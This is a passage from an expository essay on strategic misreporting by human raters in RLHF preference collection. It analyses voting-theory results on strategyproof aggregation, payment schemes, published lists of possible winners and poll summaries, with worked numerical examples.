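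Both options can produce poor results. Suppose there are ten raters and the method always follows the first. Her favorite might be the last choice of the other nine, who all like her second choice best. The method then delivers a total reward of about 1 when it could have delivered almost 10. If the method always chooses between the same two outputs, nobody may want either. A later theorem of Gibbard's shows that picking at random among such rules doesn't escape the limit. All this concerns worst-case preferences, so it doesn't show how much a strategyproof rule would lose with ordinary raters.

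To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and accept a rule that is only approximately strategyproof. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) for each rater, which is the set of weights that best fits her answers, and puts a margin of error around it. For each feature, it takes the median weight across raters, and the margins of error produce a range of possible medians. It scores each policy by its lowest reward within that range and selects the policy with the highest score.

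The key assumption is that policies can vary each feature independently. The best policy then maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. A rater can change the policy only by changing the sign of a median, so the argument for a single scale applies to each feature separately. The brevity and caution example breaks this assumption, because the developer can get more brevity only by giving up caution. Real responses probably often break it too, since a reply can't contain every useful warning and still be very short.

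If the developer knew exactly which weights each rater was reporting, honesty would be her best strategy under this algorithm. Estimation errors can flip the sign of a median, however, and that leaves some room for a lie to pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rater's gain from lying is no more than

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features and κ is larger when her comparisons give little information about some of the policies that could result. Giving each rater four times as many comparisons halves the limit, if they are equally informative. The comparisons have to cover every policy that a lie might bring about, whereas the usual guarantees for RLHF require good coverage only of the best one.

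The algorithm's policy also falls short of the best possible one, and the shortfall has two parts. Ignoring logarithms, the first is proportional to √(d/k) and shrinks as more raters join. The second is proportional to k√(d/n) and grows with the number of raters. A developer who doubles the number of raters must therefore collect four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second part from growing.

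Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the algorithm converges to the best policy as raters and comparisons increase. This holds only if the median weight approaches the average weight, as it does when raters' views are spread symmetrically. In a version of the Pell Grant example, 20% of students might give the information a weight of +10 and the other 80% a weight of −1. The average would be +1.2 and the median −1, and recruiting more students in the same proportions wouldn't change either number. The algorithm would leave the information out even though including it would increase total reward.

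### When only the direction of a choice counts

Ordinary RLHF may be closer to strategyproof than these examples suggest. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features. They study a model that, once deployed, chooses between pairs of outputs like those in its training data. They prove that pooled RLHF gives every person the same expected benefit as a much simpler procedure, which picks a rater at random for each question and uses the output she chose. The proof uses the same balance between predicted and observed wins that leads to the Borda count.

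Under the simple procedure, a rater can't gain by lying about which output she prefers. Her answer matters only if the procedure happens to pick her for that question, and then a lie gets her the output she likes less. Her answer to one question doesn't affect any other question. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a family of rules they call voting by issues is also strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting. Under these rules, each question has its own vote, and an extra vote for an option never reduces its chance of being chosen.

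A rater can still benefit from exaggerating the strength of a preference. Suppose she honestly picks B over C 60% of the time. If the procedure picks her for that question, B has a 60% chance of winning, which she can raise to 100% by choosing B every time. If her honest answers were perfectly consistent, she could falsify only the direction of her choice, and that would hurt her. RLHF therefore approaches a strategyproof rule as raters' honest answers become more consistent.

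The rater who always picks B may be lying or just taking more care than usual, depending partly on how lying is defined. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a misreport as a change in the weights behind all of a rater's answers. They argue that if they let her alter individual answers, they could no longer tell strategy from correcting random slips.

This result differs from the Borda example, where raters benefited under RLHF from choosing A over C when they preferred C, because the developer uses the scores differently. In the Borda example, the developer wanted the single output with the highest score, so a one-point lead was enough to determine the choice. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' analysis, the model keeps choosing between pairs and produces each output about as often as raters picked it. If one of the nine raters falsely chose A over C, she would see slightly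 more of A, slightly less of C, and no more of B, which would leave her worse off.

The incentive to lie about direction should therefore depend on how hard the developer optimizes. A policy trained only to maximize the score always picks the top-scoring response, even when its lead is narrow. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the policy's choices more varied, which weakens the incentive. Most RLHF probably falls between these extremes, but neither paper measures where.

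Collecting preferences in rounds may also violate the conditions behind the result. The procedure is strategyproof only if a rater's answers don't affect how much influence she has. Dropping raters who disagree with the majority violates this condition, and so would reweighting raters over time. The questions in training must also match those the model will face once deployed, and comparisons drawn from an older version of the policy may not match them.

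A strategyproof rule of this kind can also sacrifice much welfare. If each rater has the same influence on every question, the rule is equivalent to a random dictatorship, which picks one person by lottery and gives her whatever she wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its welfare loss relative to the best outcome has no upper limit. The loss is worst in cases like the Pell Grant example, where a small group cares intensely about something that a large majority mildly opposes.

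Wojtowicz and colleagues found much smaller losses in four sets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, trolley problems and language model responses. The last set came from 2,387 people. The pattern behind the worst cases did not arise in any of the four, and losses were smaller where majorities were larger. The losses were calculated from preferences fitted to people's recorded choices. They estimate the loss from using a strategyproof rule if those choices were honest, and do not measure how often raters lie.

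### Charging raters for their influence

A developer could also make lying unprofitable by charging raters for the effect of their answers. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) considers groups that each submit a whole reward model to a developer, who combines them. Without payments, a group can gain by lying in most circumstances, for example by understating how much it likes its second choice. The only groups that never have a reason to lie are those that value every output equally.

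The standard solution in economics is a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each participant for the loss her report imposes on the others. In the brevity and caution example, the second rater loses 1/2 when the first rater's lie replaces a with b. If the first rater has to pay that 1/2, she ends up with 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. By answering honestly, she gets 1/2 and pays nothing. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts these payments to allocating resources among people who give comparisons instead of exact values.

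In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask raters to divide 100% among several answers according to how much they like each one. They assume that a rater wants the combined result to be close to her own view and her costs to be low. They set the costs so that reporting her true view is her best strategy.

These schemes assume that a rater's interest in the model and her interest in money can be measured in the same units. If $5 means little to one rater and a lot to another, the first can afford to buy more influence. The schemes also charge people developers normally pay, although a platform could deduct the charge from their wages. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical for this kind of work.

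*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses these proposals alongside peer prediction, which pays raters according to how their answers relate to other people's. Peer prediction addresses a different motive. It can give a rater who wants money a reason to be careful and honest, but a rater who cares enough about the model may accept lower pay to influence it.

To charge each rater for her influence, the developer must also know which answers come from the same person. Conitzer and colleagues call a rule "false-name-proof" if nobody can gain by taking part through several accounts. The median is strategyproof but not false-name-proof. In the example with scores of 3, 6 and 6, the first rater could open two more accounts and report an honest 3 from each, which would lower the median from 6 to 3.

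## How a list of remaining contenders makes a false answer safe

In the 23-rater example, the raters who lied to help B risked electing A, the output they liked least. A rater who knew that A could no longer win would not face this risk. *Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019) studies voters who have this kind of knowledge. In its model, an organizer collects preferences one comparison at a time and shows each voter which options can still win. A shorter 2015 version with the same title, by the same four researchers, contains the main theorem and a first set of simulations. The work comes from voting theory and doesn't mention reward models, but it is the closest formal match to raters who see interim results.

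### One comparison at a time

The organizer, called the voting center, wants to find the Borda winner among m options. Each voter has a private ranking, which here gives m points to her first choice and 1 to her last. A fixed order among the options settles ties. The center starts out knowing nobody's ranking and repeats five steps:

1. It works out which options can still win, given all the answers so far.
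2. It picks one voter and two options to ask her about.
3. It shows her the list of options that can still win.
4. She says which of the two she prefers, truthfully or not.
5. The center records her answer and everything that follows from it. If she has put a above b and b above c, it also records a above c.

An option is a possible winner if it would win under at least one set of complete rankings that fits the recorded answers, and a necessary winner if it would win under all such sets. The center stops asking questions as soon as there is a necessary winner, usually long before it has everyone's full ranking. Dery, who was also first author on *Lie on the Fly*, reports in the doctoral thesis *Preference Elicitation for Group Decisions Using Voting Theory* that well-chosen questions can cut the information needed by more than half.

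Earlier work on such questioning assumed that voters answer sincerely and see no interim results. Naamani-Dery and colleagues drop both assumptions. They point out that voters could learn interim results from a published list, from discussing their answers with each other, or from a leak.

The list can be hard to compute. Xia and Conitzer (2014), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, prove that deciding whether an option is a possible winner under Borda is NP-complete, even if each voter has left no more than four pairs undecided. This means no known method stays fast in every case as the number of options grows. Checking for a necessary winner is easy, so the center can always tell quickly whether to stop. Naamani-Dery and colleagues write that the center can compute the list efficiently, but one of the papers they cite, by Konczak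 and Lang (2005), contains a proof in which Xia and Conitzer had found a mistake.

The difficulty matters less with around ten options, because for any fixed number of options the computing time grows only moderately with the number of voters. A center could also use a rougher test and drop an option only when its highest attainable total is below some rival's guaranteed minimum. This test never removes a real contender, but it may keep an option that cannot win, because it ignores that a voter can't give two options the same rank.

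### A lie without risk

Suppose six raters are choosing a house style for a model's replies: short (c1), medium (c2) or long (c3). A first place earns 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1, and ties go to the option with the lower number. Five raters have already given full rankings. The sixth prefers short to medium and medium to long, and the center has not asked her anything yet.

| Rankings | c1 (short) | c2 (medium) | c3 (long) |
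|---|---|---|---|
| Three raters: c3, c2, c1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| One rater: c1, c3, c2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| One rater: c2, c1, c3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total from these five | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Total if the sixth reports c1, c2, c3 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Total if the sixth reports c2, c1, c3 | 10 | 13 | 13 |

Short replies (c1) can reach 11 points at most, and long replies (c3) are sure of at least 13. The center's list therefore contains only medium replies (c2) and c3. If the sixth rater answers honestly, c3, her last choice, wins by 13 to 12. If she falsely says that she prefers c2 to c1, and then truthfully says that she prefers c1 to c3, the center completes her ranking as c2, c1, c3. Then c2 and c3 tie at 13, and c2, her second choice, wins the tie.

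She can tell that this lie is safe without knowing any of the totals. If she ranks honestly, c2 wins as long as c3 leads it by no more than 1 point among the other five raters, and the false ranking raises that limit to 2. The lie therefore changes the winner only when the lead is exactly 2, and that change is in her favor. It also takes a point from c1, her favorite, but c1 couldn't have won anyway.

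Without the list, she would have to worry about that point. If the other five raters had given each option 10 points, her honest ranking would make her favorite, c1, the winner with 13. The false ranking would give c1 only 12 and make c2 the winner with 13.

Naamani-Dery and colleagues call a false ranking locally dominant over the voter's current ranking if, among the situations that fit the list and her own earlier answers, it leads to a winner she truly prefers in at least one and a worse winner in none. The sixth rater's false ranking is locally dominant when she has seen the list, but not when she hasn't.

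### Which lies qualify

Their main theorem describes all locally dominant lies. Take a voter's current ranking and look only at where the contenders stand, meaning the options on the list. A changed ranking is locally dominant if and only if:

- the contenders stay in the same order;
- the distance between neighboring contenders never shrinks;
- at least one of those distances grows.

In the 2019 version, the printed formula for the last condition is also satisfied if the distance stays the same. The sentence introducing the theorem requires the distance to grow, as does the formula in the 2015 version.

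The conditions follow from how Borda works. The number of places between two contenders in a voter's ranking is the number of points by which she helps one against the other. If she reverses two contenders, she elects the worse one whenever they are otherwise tied. If she moves them closer together, the better one may lose a race it would have narrowly won. If every distance stays the same, her change has no effect. She can put eliminated options anywhere, because the center drops an option only when no way of completing the rankings, including hers, would let it win. She therefore lies by moving eliminated options between a contender she likes and one she likes less, which widens the gap.

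This also explains why a cautious voter has no safe lie before the center eliminates anything. If every option might still win, neighboring contenders are always one place apart, so she can't widen the distance between two of them without reversing the order of some pair. In this model, then, voters lie only because they see the list of remaining contenders.

Earlier answers restrict what a liar can do. The center will notice an answer that contradicts the record, and Naamani-Dery and colleagues assume it can punish the voter, for instance by discarding all her answers. A liar must therefore keep in mind a complete ranking that fits everything she has said. She also cannot take an answer back, because the center never repeats a question or asks one whose answer it can infer.

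Suppose the center had asked the sixth rater about c1 and c2 at the start, when all three styles could still win. She would have truthfully put c1 above c2. Once c1 dropped off the list, she would want to move it between c2 and c3, but her recorded answer would keep it above c2. She could not increase the distance between c2 and c3, and c3 would win.

False answers bind the voter in the same way. Once she has moved an eliminated option, she must answer later questions from the changed ranking, even where it differs from her real one. Naamani-Dery and colleagues therefore assume that she changes her current ranking as little as possible at each step, to keep the most freedom for later questions. They measure a change by the number of pairs whose order it reverses. In their 2019 version, the voter finds the rankings closest to her current one that allow the false answer, and lies only if one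 of these is also locally dominant. Under the 2015 definition, she looked for the closest ranking among the locally dominant ones, so she could lie in some cases where the 2019 voter would stay honest.

Finding such a lie takes little computation. The researchers' algorithm tries each position where the two options in the question could be adjacent in reverse order. It also moves any other options that earlier answers tie to them, counts the reversed pairs, and checks the distances between contenders. Once the list is known, the number of steps grows at most with the cube of the number of options. A person with three options could do it in her head, as the sixth rater did. With ten, she would probably need software or a rule of thumb, such as always ranking a contender above an eliminated option.

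### Questions that get honest answers

A voter in this model always answers truthfully when both options in the question are contenders, because a locally dominant lie keeps the contenders in their true order. Naamani-Dery and colleagues call such a question a safe query. Even voters who have lied before answer it truthfully, since their false rankings preserve that order too. A careful voting center asks only safe queries until none are left.

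The center may run out of safe questions before it has a winner. When two contenders remain, the only safe question is which of them a rater prefers, but the Borda winner also depends on how many places apart she ranks them. In the example, a careful center would first ask the sixth rater to choose between c2 and c3, and she would truthfully choose c2. That doesn't settle the election, because c2 wins if she ranks c1 in the middle and c3 wins if she ranks c1 first or last. The center therefore has to ask her about c1, and she answers that question falsely.

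The center could instead let a majority decide between the last two contenders. In the example, c3 would win by four raters to two, and it also wins under Borda when raters answer honestly. But majority rule and Borda sometimes produce different winners, so the center could no longer be certain of finding the Borda winner.

In the 2015 simulations, the careful version of random questioning also allowed questions about two eliminated options, and these are not always safe. Suppose a voter ranks four options a, p, b, q, and only p and q can still win. Asked about a and b, she can falsely choose b and change her ranking to p, b, a, q. This puts two eliminated options between p and q instead of one, which helps p against q. The 2019 definition excludes such questions by requiring both options to be contenders.

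### The simulations

Naamani-Dery and colleagues simulated elections with real rankings from four data sets to see how much damage this kind of lying does. They drew rankings at random to form groups of 4 to 100 voters, and ran each setting 800 times, 40 times for each of 20 groups. A simulated voter lied whenever she found an opportunity that met the conditions above.

They compared choosing questions at random, which means picking a random voter and a random pair of options, with the expected-score method, which always asks about the option that currently has the highest score. Dery says the expected-score method is meant to find the option most likely to win and the voter likely to add most to that option's score, so that the center can confirm a winner early.

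| Data set | Rankings available | Options | Answers falsified, on average | Runs in which lying changed the winner, random questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 5,000 | 10 | 0.3% | 9% |
| Courses 2003 | 146 | 8 | 0.3% | 11% |
| Courses 2004 | 153 | 7 | 0.5% | 13% |
| T-shirts | 30 | 11 | 0.3% | 16% |

The fourth column averages over all the experiments, while the last column shows the method under which lying did the most harm. The highest rate of false answers in any setting was 1.14%, with four voters, random questions and the 2004 course data. Honest voters always produce the true Borda winner, so lying caused every changed winner in the table.

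The rates of false answers look small beside the rates of changed winners because each election has many questions. Four voters ranking seven options can answer at most 84 comparisons, so even a rate of 1.14% means no more than about one false answer per election. An election with 300 questions and a rate of 0.3% also has about one. If the researchers counted only the questions at which a voter revised her ranking, the figures also leave out later answers that were false because of an earlier revision. The share of elections with a changed winner is more useful for deciding whether to publish a list.

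Lying is less likely to change the winner in a larger group. In the sushi simulations of the 2015 version with ten voters, lying changed the winner in 15% of runs with random questions and in 4.25% with the expected-score method. A careful center reduced both figures to 0.37%, or 3 runs in 800. With 50 to 250 voters, lying never changed the winner under either method, because a few extra points between two contenders seldom decide an election of that size.

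The 2019 simulations also produced the fewest lies when a careful center chose at random among safe questions, and the most when an ordinary center chose at random among all questions. The expected-score method came in between, with or without a careful center. Carefulness helps this method less because the center needs a safe question that involves the current leader, and when there is none, it asks an unsafe one about the leader. The method is therefore more open to lying than random questioning only if the center asking random questions is careful. The researchers omit this condition when they write in their conclusion that advanced methods such as this one are more open to lying.

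### The cost in extra questions

Naamani-Dery and colleagues conclude that a careful center reduces lying but needs more questions to find a winner. Their results only partly support this conclusion and differ between the two methods.

With the expected-score method, the center needed significantly more questions when voters lied than when they were honest. The researchers suggest that false answers keep options on the list that honest answers would have removed. Once voters were lying, a careful center did not need significantly more questions than an ordinary one, so most of the extra questions seem to come from the lying rather than the center's caution.

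Under random questioning, the careful center with lying voters needed fewer questions than an ordinary center with either lying or honest voters in three of the four data sets. In the fourth, Sushi, the ordinary center with lying voters needed the fewest. The 2015 simulations had already shown that lying could speed up random questioning, a result the researchers called surprising and in need of further study. A likely reason for the careful center's advantage is that it stops asking about pairs in which neither option can still win.

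An organizer who now picks questions at random could reduce both lies and the number of questions by choosing questions carefully. An organizer who uses the expected-score method would gain less, because that method already needs fewer questions than random selection in most of the comparisons.

### Is publishing the list "quite safe"?

From these results, Naamani-Dery and colleagues conclude that publishing the list of possible winners is "quite safe from a manipulation perspective." The 2015 sushi results support this conclusion for groups of 50 or more, but publishing the list may not be safe enough for small groups. A 15% chance of the wrong winner may be acceptable to ten people choosing a restaurant, but it is high for a panel of ten deciding what a model may say about abortion.

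The simulated voters are also unusually cautious, since they lie only when a lie cannot hurt them. Many people would accept a small risk of a worse result for a good chance of a better one. In the 23-rater example, all three outputs would be on the list, so a simulated voter would never tell the B supporters' lie, even though it can get them a better result. The measured rates therefore leave out risky lies. A summary with more detail than a list, such as a running tally, could make some of those lies safe.

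Other features of the simulations push the rates up. Every voter lies at every opportunity, whereas some real people would answer honestly on principle or fail to notice that they could gain. Neither set of experiments had human participants, so the results show how much harm a particular strategy does if everyone uses it, but not how many people would use it.

The voters are also short-sighted. Each assumes that everyone else answers truthfully and ignores how her own answer will change the next list. A locally dominant lie still can't hurt her as long as the others' remaining answers stay fixed, whether or not they are truthful. It can backfire only if it changes the list and the new list leads others to answer differently. To defend the assumption of short-sightedness, the researchers cite experiments in which people reasoned only a step or two ahead about each other. The assumption seems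 reasonable for raters who work alone and never meet, but less so for a group of employees or activists who discuss their answers.

The chance that one lie changes the winner also depends on how close the contest is. We can learn little from rankings of sushi, courses and T-shirts about how evenly raters would divide over a political answer. The T-shirt groups are also a weak test because the researchers sampled groups of up to 100 voters, with repeats, from only 30 rankings, so the larger groups contained many duplicate rankings.

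### From one winner to a reward model

The theorem applies most directly when a developer asks raters to choose from a short list, such as five candidate models to release or several drafts of a rule. If the developer names the finalists partway through and counts the answers by Borda, raters can use the eliminated candidates as filler in their rankings. This misreporting is safe only if the eliminated candidates stay eliminated. The voting center drops an option when the recorded answers rule it out completely, but a developer is more likely to drop one because its estimated score looks too low, and may bring it back if later answers are better. A rater who has voted against her eliminated favorite would then regret it.

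Reward model training matches this example less closely, although pooled comparisons rank outputs roughly by Borda count. If a reward model gave c1, c2 and c3 separate scores and learned from all 18 comparisons by the six raters, the sixth rater's lie would raise c2 to the same score as c3. Training has no tie-breaking order, so the reward would not push the policy toward one over the other. The sixth rater would still gain, because she would get some medium replies instead of none.

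But real reward models score outputs by features that many outputs share. Suppose the reward model scores replies only by length. If every rater is honest, the longer reply wins 11 of the 18 comparisons, and the reward model learns to score longer replies higher. When the sixth rater falsely says she prefers the medium reply to the short one, the longer reply wins 12. The reward model then gives length more weight, and long replies move further ahead of medium ones. The same false answer that protected her from c3 in the election now helps c3. A large reward model uses many more features, so a rater would find it very hard to predict whether her lie would help or hurt her. This uncertainty probably discourages some misreporting, but it also means that a lie can damage the model in ways the rater never intended.

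A liar also has more freedom in RLHF. The voting center can catch contradictions because it repeatedly asks each voter about the same few options. RLHF raters mostly see new prompts and replies, so a rater's answers seldom overlap enough to contradict each other, and a liar doesn't have to maintain a consistent false ranking. Developers also can't treat inconsistency as a sign of lying, since the work of Ghafouri and colleagues suggests that sincere raters can be inconsistent too.

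Safe queries carry over only partly to AI preference collection. When a developer draws both replies from the latest policy, raters compare outputs that the model might produce, much as a careful center asks only about contenders. However, the theorem protects only the direction of an answer, not its strength. In the voting model, a voter can exaggerate her preference for one contender over another only by moving eliminated options between them. A rater using Meta's four-step scale can exaggerate without any eliminated options, so asking only about contenders would not stop her.

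## What the summary says and what it lets a rater work out

An organizer can publish many things besides a list of possible winners. In *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, Reijngoud and Endriss (2012) compare opinion polls that reveal anything from the current winner's name to every voter's full ballot, and examine when each kind gives a voter a reason to lie. They study elections through proofs and simulations, not human participants, but their definitions fit any interim summary.

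### Information functions

Reijngoud and Endriss define a poll information function, π, as a rule that turns a set of ballots into whatever the organizer publishes. Let b stand for all the ballots. Voter i knows her own ballot, b_i, and how π works, so she can rule out any ballots from the others that would have led to a different publication. The situations she can't rule out form her information set:

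W_i = { c : π(b_i, c) = π(b) }

Here c stands for any ballots the other voters might have cast. A voter has a safe lie if, when the others keep their ballots the same, some false ballot leads to a better winner for her in at least one of these situations and a worse winner in none. This is the test for a locally dominant lie, applied to any kind of summary.

In the earlier example with 23 raters and three outputs, C wins the Borda count by one point if everyone is honest. Suppose the organizer publishes a summary of these honest answers and then lets one rater change her ranking, with ties going to the earlier letter. The table shows whether she has a safe lie if her honest ranking is A, B, C (shared by four raters) or B, C, A (shared by nine).

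| What the organizer publishes | In this example | Rater with A, B, C | Rater with B, C, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | No | No |
| Winner | C | Yes | No |
| Ranking | C, B, A | Yes | No |
| Pairwise majorities | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | No | No |
| Majorities with margins | 12–11, 13–10, 15–8 | Yes | Yes |
| Scores | C 25, B 24, A 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Full answers | All 23 rankings | Yes | Yes |

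The rater who ranks the options A, B, C needs to know only that C, her last choice, is winning. If she moves B above A, B gains a point, A loses one and C keeps its total. The winner will be either C, as before, or B, which she prefers. Here B ties with C at 25 points and wins the tie.

The rater whose true ranking is B, C, A would have to move A above C, which takes a point from C but gives one to A, her last choice. If she knows only the order of the totals, they could be 24 for C, 23 for B and 22 for A. Her lie would then bring all three to 23, and A would win the tie. Once she sees the real totals, she knows that A can reach only 21 and that the lie is safe.

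The pairwise majorities form a cycle here, so neither rater can tell from them which output leads on points. With the margins, either rater can add up each output's wins: A has 12 + 8 = 20, B has 11 + 13 = 24 and C has 10 + 15 = 25. A developer who publishes head-to-head results with margins for every pair of outputs therefore also reveals the Borda totals.

### Does more detail always mean more lying?

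One summary is at least as informative as another if it rules out every situation the other rules out. Reijngoud and Endriss prove that if an aggregation rule ever allows a safe lie under one summary, it also allows one under any more informative summary. This is because, in a situation where the lie helps, the more informative summary leaves open that situation and only others that the first summary also leaves open. The lie still helps in that situation and hurts in none of the others, so it is still safe.

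Not all summaries can be ordered this way, and the order depends on the aggregation rule. In the master's thesis *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, Reijngoud (2011) draws up separate orders for Borda and for the Copeland rule, which scores an option by the number of head-to-head contests it wins minus the number it loses. The pairwise majorities determine every Copeland score, but they don't determine the Borda winner. That is why, under Borda, the rater with the ranking A, B, C has a safe lie when she knows the winner but not when she knows the majorities.

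The result also shows only that a safe lie exists in some situation, which need not be the actual one. Suppose the totals were 35 for C, 20 for B and 14 for A. A rater who ranks them A, B, C and knew only the winner would still have a safe lie, because for all she knows B could be one point behind C. Seeing the scores would remove her reason to lie, because she would realize that the lie could achieve nothing.

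Reijngoud and Endriss point out that having less information makes a voter more likely to change her ballot in one way, because she may think she can affect the result when she can't, and less likely in another, because she can rule out fewer bad outcomes. They simulated plurality elections, in which each voter names one option, with 50 voters and five options. Cautious voters could change their ballots one at a time, with a new poll after each change. Every election had an option that would beat each of the others head to head if everyone voted honestly. This option won significantly more often with polls that gave scores than with no polls. With polls that gave only the ranking, the difference was not significant, and in 62% of elections some voter still wanted to change her ballot after 10,000 rounds.

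In these simulations, the more detailed poll led to better results even though voters used it to vote strategically. In a second set of simulations, voters moved their favorite among the two or three leaders to the top of their ballots. Polls again improved results under plurality but had no significant effect under Borda, the closest of these rules to pooled RLHF comparisons. The simulated voters' preferences were random, with every ranking equally likely, and raters who share tastes might behave differently.

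### Results for particular rules

Most of Reijngoud and Endriss's theorems cover a whole class of voting rules, such as all those that award points by rank. The table applies their results to five particular rules. Three are Borda, Copeland and plurality. The other two are antiplurality, where each voter names one option to reject, and maximin, which scores an option by its worst head-to-head result. The table assumes m ≥ 3 options and a fixed order for breaking ties.

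| Summary | No voter ever has a safe lie | Some voter has a safe lie in some situation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Borda, plurality and antiplurality, with at least 2m − 2 voters; maximin, with at least 3 | |
| Winner | Antiplurality, with at least 2m − 2 voters | Borda and plurality, with at least 4 voters |
| Pairwise majorities | Plurality, with at least 10 voters | Maximin, with an even number of voters |
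| Majorities with margins | | Borda, Copeland and maximin |
| Scores | | Borda, plurality and antiplurality |

The last two rows follow from an extension of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. If every option can win and the rule doesn't simply follow one voter, a safe lie exists whenever a voter can use the summary to work out which option would win for each ballot she might cast. Borda scores allow this, because she can subtract the points her own ranking gives and add the points any other ranking would give.

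Antiplurality does better when the organizer announces only the winner. A rater can lie only by rejecting something other than the option she likes least, and doing so might let that option win, because she can't tell from the winner alone how many others have rejected it. However, this advantage comes from asking each rater for very little, so a developer would learn which outputs people reject but almost nothing about which they like.

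Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, had earlier remarked that, under most rules, a voter who knows only the current winner has no safe lie, so an organizer need not keep the winner secret. This looks like the opposite conclusion, but their current winner is based only on the other voters' ballots, while Reijngoud and Endriss also count the voter's own honest ballot.

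The difference matters to the rater whose honest ranking is A, B, C. Suppose she learns that C leads among the other 22 raters but doesn't know their totals, which are 21 for A, 22 for B and 23 for C. Her honest ranking would bring all three to 23, and A, her favorite, would win the tie. If she moved B above A, B would win with 24. She can rule out defeating A this way only if the announced result already includes her support for A, as it does when raters answer the same question again and their new answers replace the old ones. When a developer adds new answers to the old, the published result doesn't yet include a rater's next answer, so the version by Conitzer, Walsh and Xia fits better.

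The two papers largely agree about voters who know nothing about the other votes. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia prove that Borda then allows no safe lies, and that the same holds for every rule that awards points by rank if there are at least 6(m − 2) voters, where m is the number of options. Reijngoud and Endriss lower that number to 2m − 2, so with five options 8 voters are enough instead of 18. They also give a four-voter counterexample to Conitzer, Walsh and Xia's claim that no safe lie exists without information under any rule that always elects an option that beats every other head to head, if there is one. Their own version of the claim requires a stricter condition, which maximin meets, on how a rule treats head-to-head ties.

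### Seeing some of the answers

A rater may see part of what others answered instead of a total, for example if she works next to them. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia model this as knowing only some of each voter's pairwise preferences. They prove that deciding whether a safe lie exists is NP-hard for Borda, even if no more than four pairs are missing from each ranking. The problem is also NP-hard for Copeland and maximin, but easy for plurality and antiplurality. They conclude that hiding even a little information makes most of the rules they study resistant to manipulation.

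Dey, Misra and Narahari (2016), in *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting*, show that the difficulty of finding a ballot that elects the liar's preferred option depends on when she needs it to succeed. An optimist looks for a ballot that succeeds for at least one way of filling in the missing preferences, while a pessimist wants one that succeeds for all of them. A third kind of voter, in between, wants a single ballot that succeeds in every case where any ballot of hers could. For a single liar under Borda or maximin, the pessimist's problem is easy and the other two are hard. All three are easy under plurality and antiplurality.

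These results offer developers limited protection because they describe how the work grows in the worst case as options are added, and a rater with three outputs has only six rankings to try. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia call computational difficulty a weak barrier, because other research had found that lies are often easy to compute in practice. The difficulty also disappears if the developer publishes totals. Under Borda, other people's answers affect the winner only through their totals, so a rater who sees them doesn't need the missing pairs. Hiding individual answers while publishing totals therefore doesn't make lying harder, though it may protect raters' privacy.

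### Which way to exaggerate

Some raters will take risks, and when scores are averaged they may lie before they see any summary. Suppose ten raters score a reply in whole numbers from 1 to 9. One of them thinks it deserves a 4 and wants the average to be as close to 4 as possible.

| Average of the other nine | Average if she reports 4 | If she reports 1 | If she reports 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
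| 3 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

Her ideal report is 40 minus the sum of the other scores, or the nearest score on the scale. If the others average 6, their sum is 54 and the result is −14, so she should report 1. If they average 3, their sum is 27 and the result is 13, so she should report 9. She can therefore use the published average to work out which way to exaggerate.

She can tell a small lie safely without knowing the exact average. If she knows only that the others average more than 4, their scores must add up to at least 37, so reporting 3 brings the overall average one tenth of a point closer to 4 and never takes it below 4. With the exact average, she can also work out how large a lie to tell. Rounding the average or adding noise to it would make the best size harder to judge, but would seldom hide which way to lie when the others' average is far from 4.

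The same summary can also lead a rater to report honestly. Suppose her honest score is 4. Without a summary, she would report 1 if she expected the others to average 6. If the summary then shows that they average exactly 4, her best report is 4. The claim that more detail can only add opportunities to lie therefore doesn't extend to raters who act on their best guess.

Suppose the developer still averages the scores but publishes the median of the other nine, which is 6. At least five raters must have given 6 or more, so she will probably conclude that she should report a low score. But if five gave exactly 6 and the other four gave 1, the nine scores add up to 34. Her honest 4 would then make the overall average 3.8, while a report of 1 would lower it to 3.5, further from her true score. She can't rule out this case from the median alone, so she can't be sure that a low report would help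 her.

If the developer also uses the median to combine the scores, she can't gain by lying, whatever summary she sees. With ten raters, this holds only if the developer picks one of the two middle scores, for example always the lower, instead of averaging them, as is common. Suppose the developer averages them and the others give 1, 2, 2, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8. Her honest 4 produces a median of 5, halfway between 4 and 6. If she reports 1, the two middle scores become 3 and 6, and the median falls to 4.5, which is closer to the 4 she wants.

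A winner-only summary gives her even less information. If raters score two replies and learn only that the first is ahead, she can't tell whether the others gave it a 6 or a 3, so she doesn't know which way to exaggerate its score. This protects against misreporting only if she cares about the scores themselves. If she just wants the second reply to beat the first, she should give it a 9 and the first a 1, with or without a summary.

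### When the author of the summary has a stake

A rater who adjusts her answer to a summary relies on the summary being true. Suppose nine raters average 6, but an organizer who wants a high score announces that they average 3. A tenth rater who wants the overall average to be 4 then reports 9 instead of 4 to pull it up, which raises the result from 5.8 to 6.3, further from what she wants.

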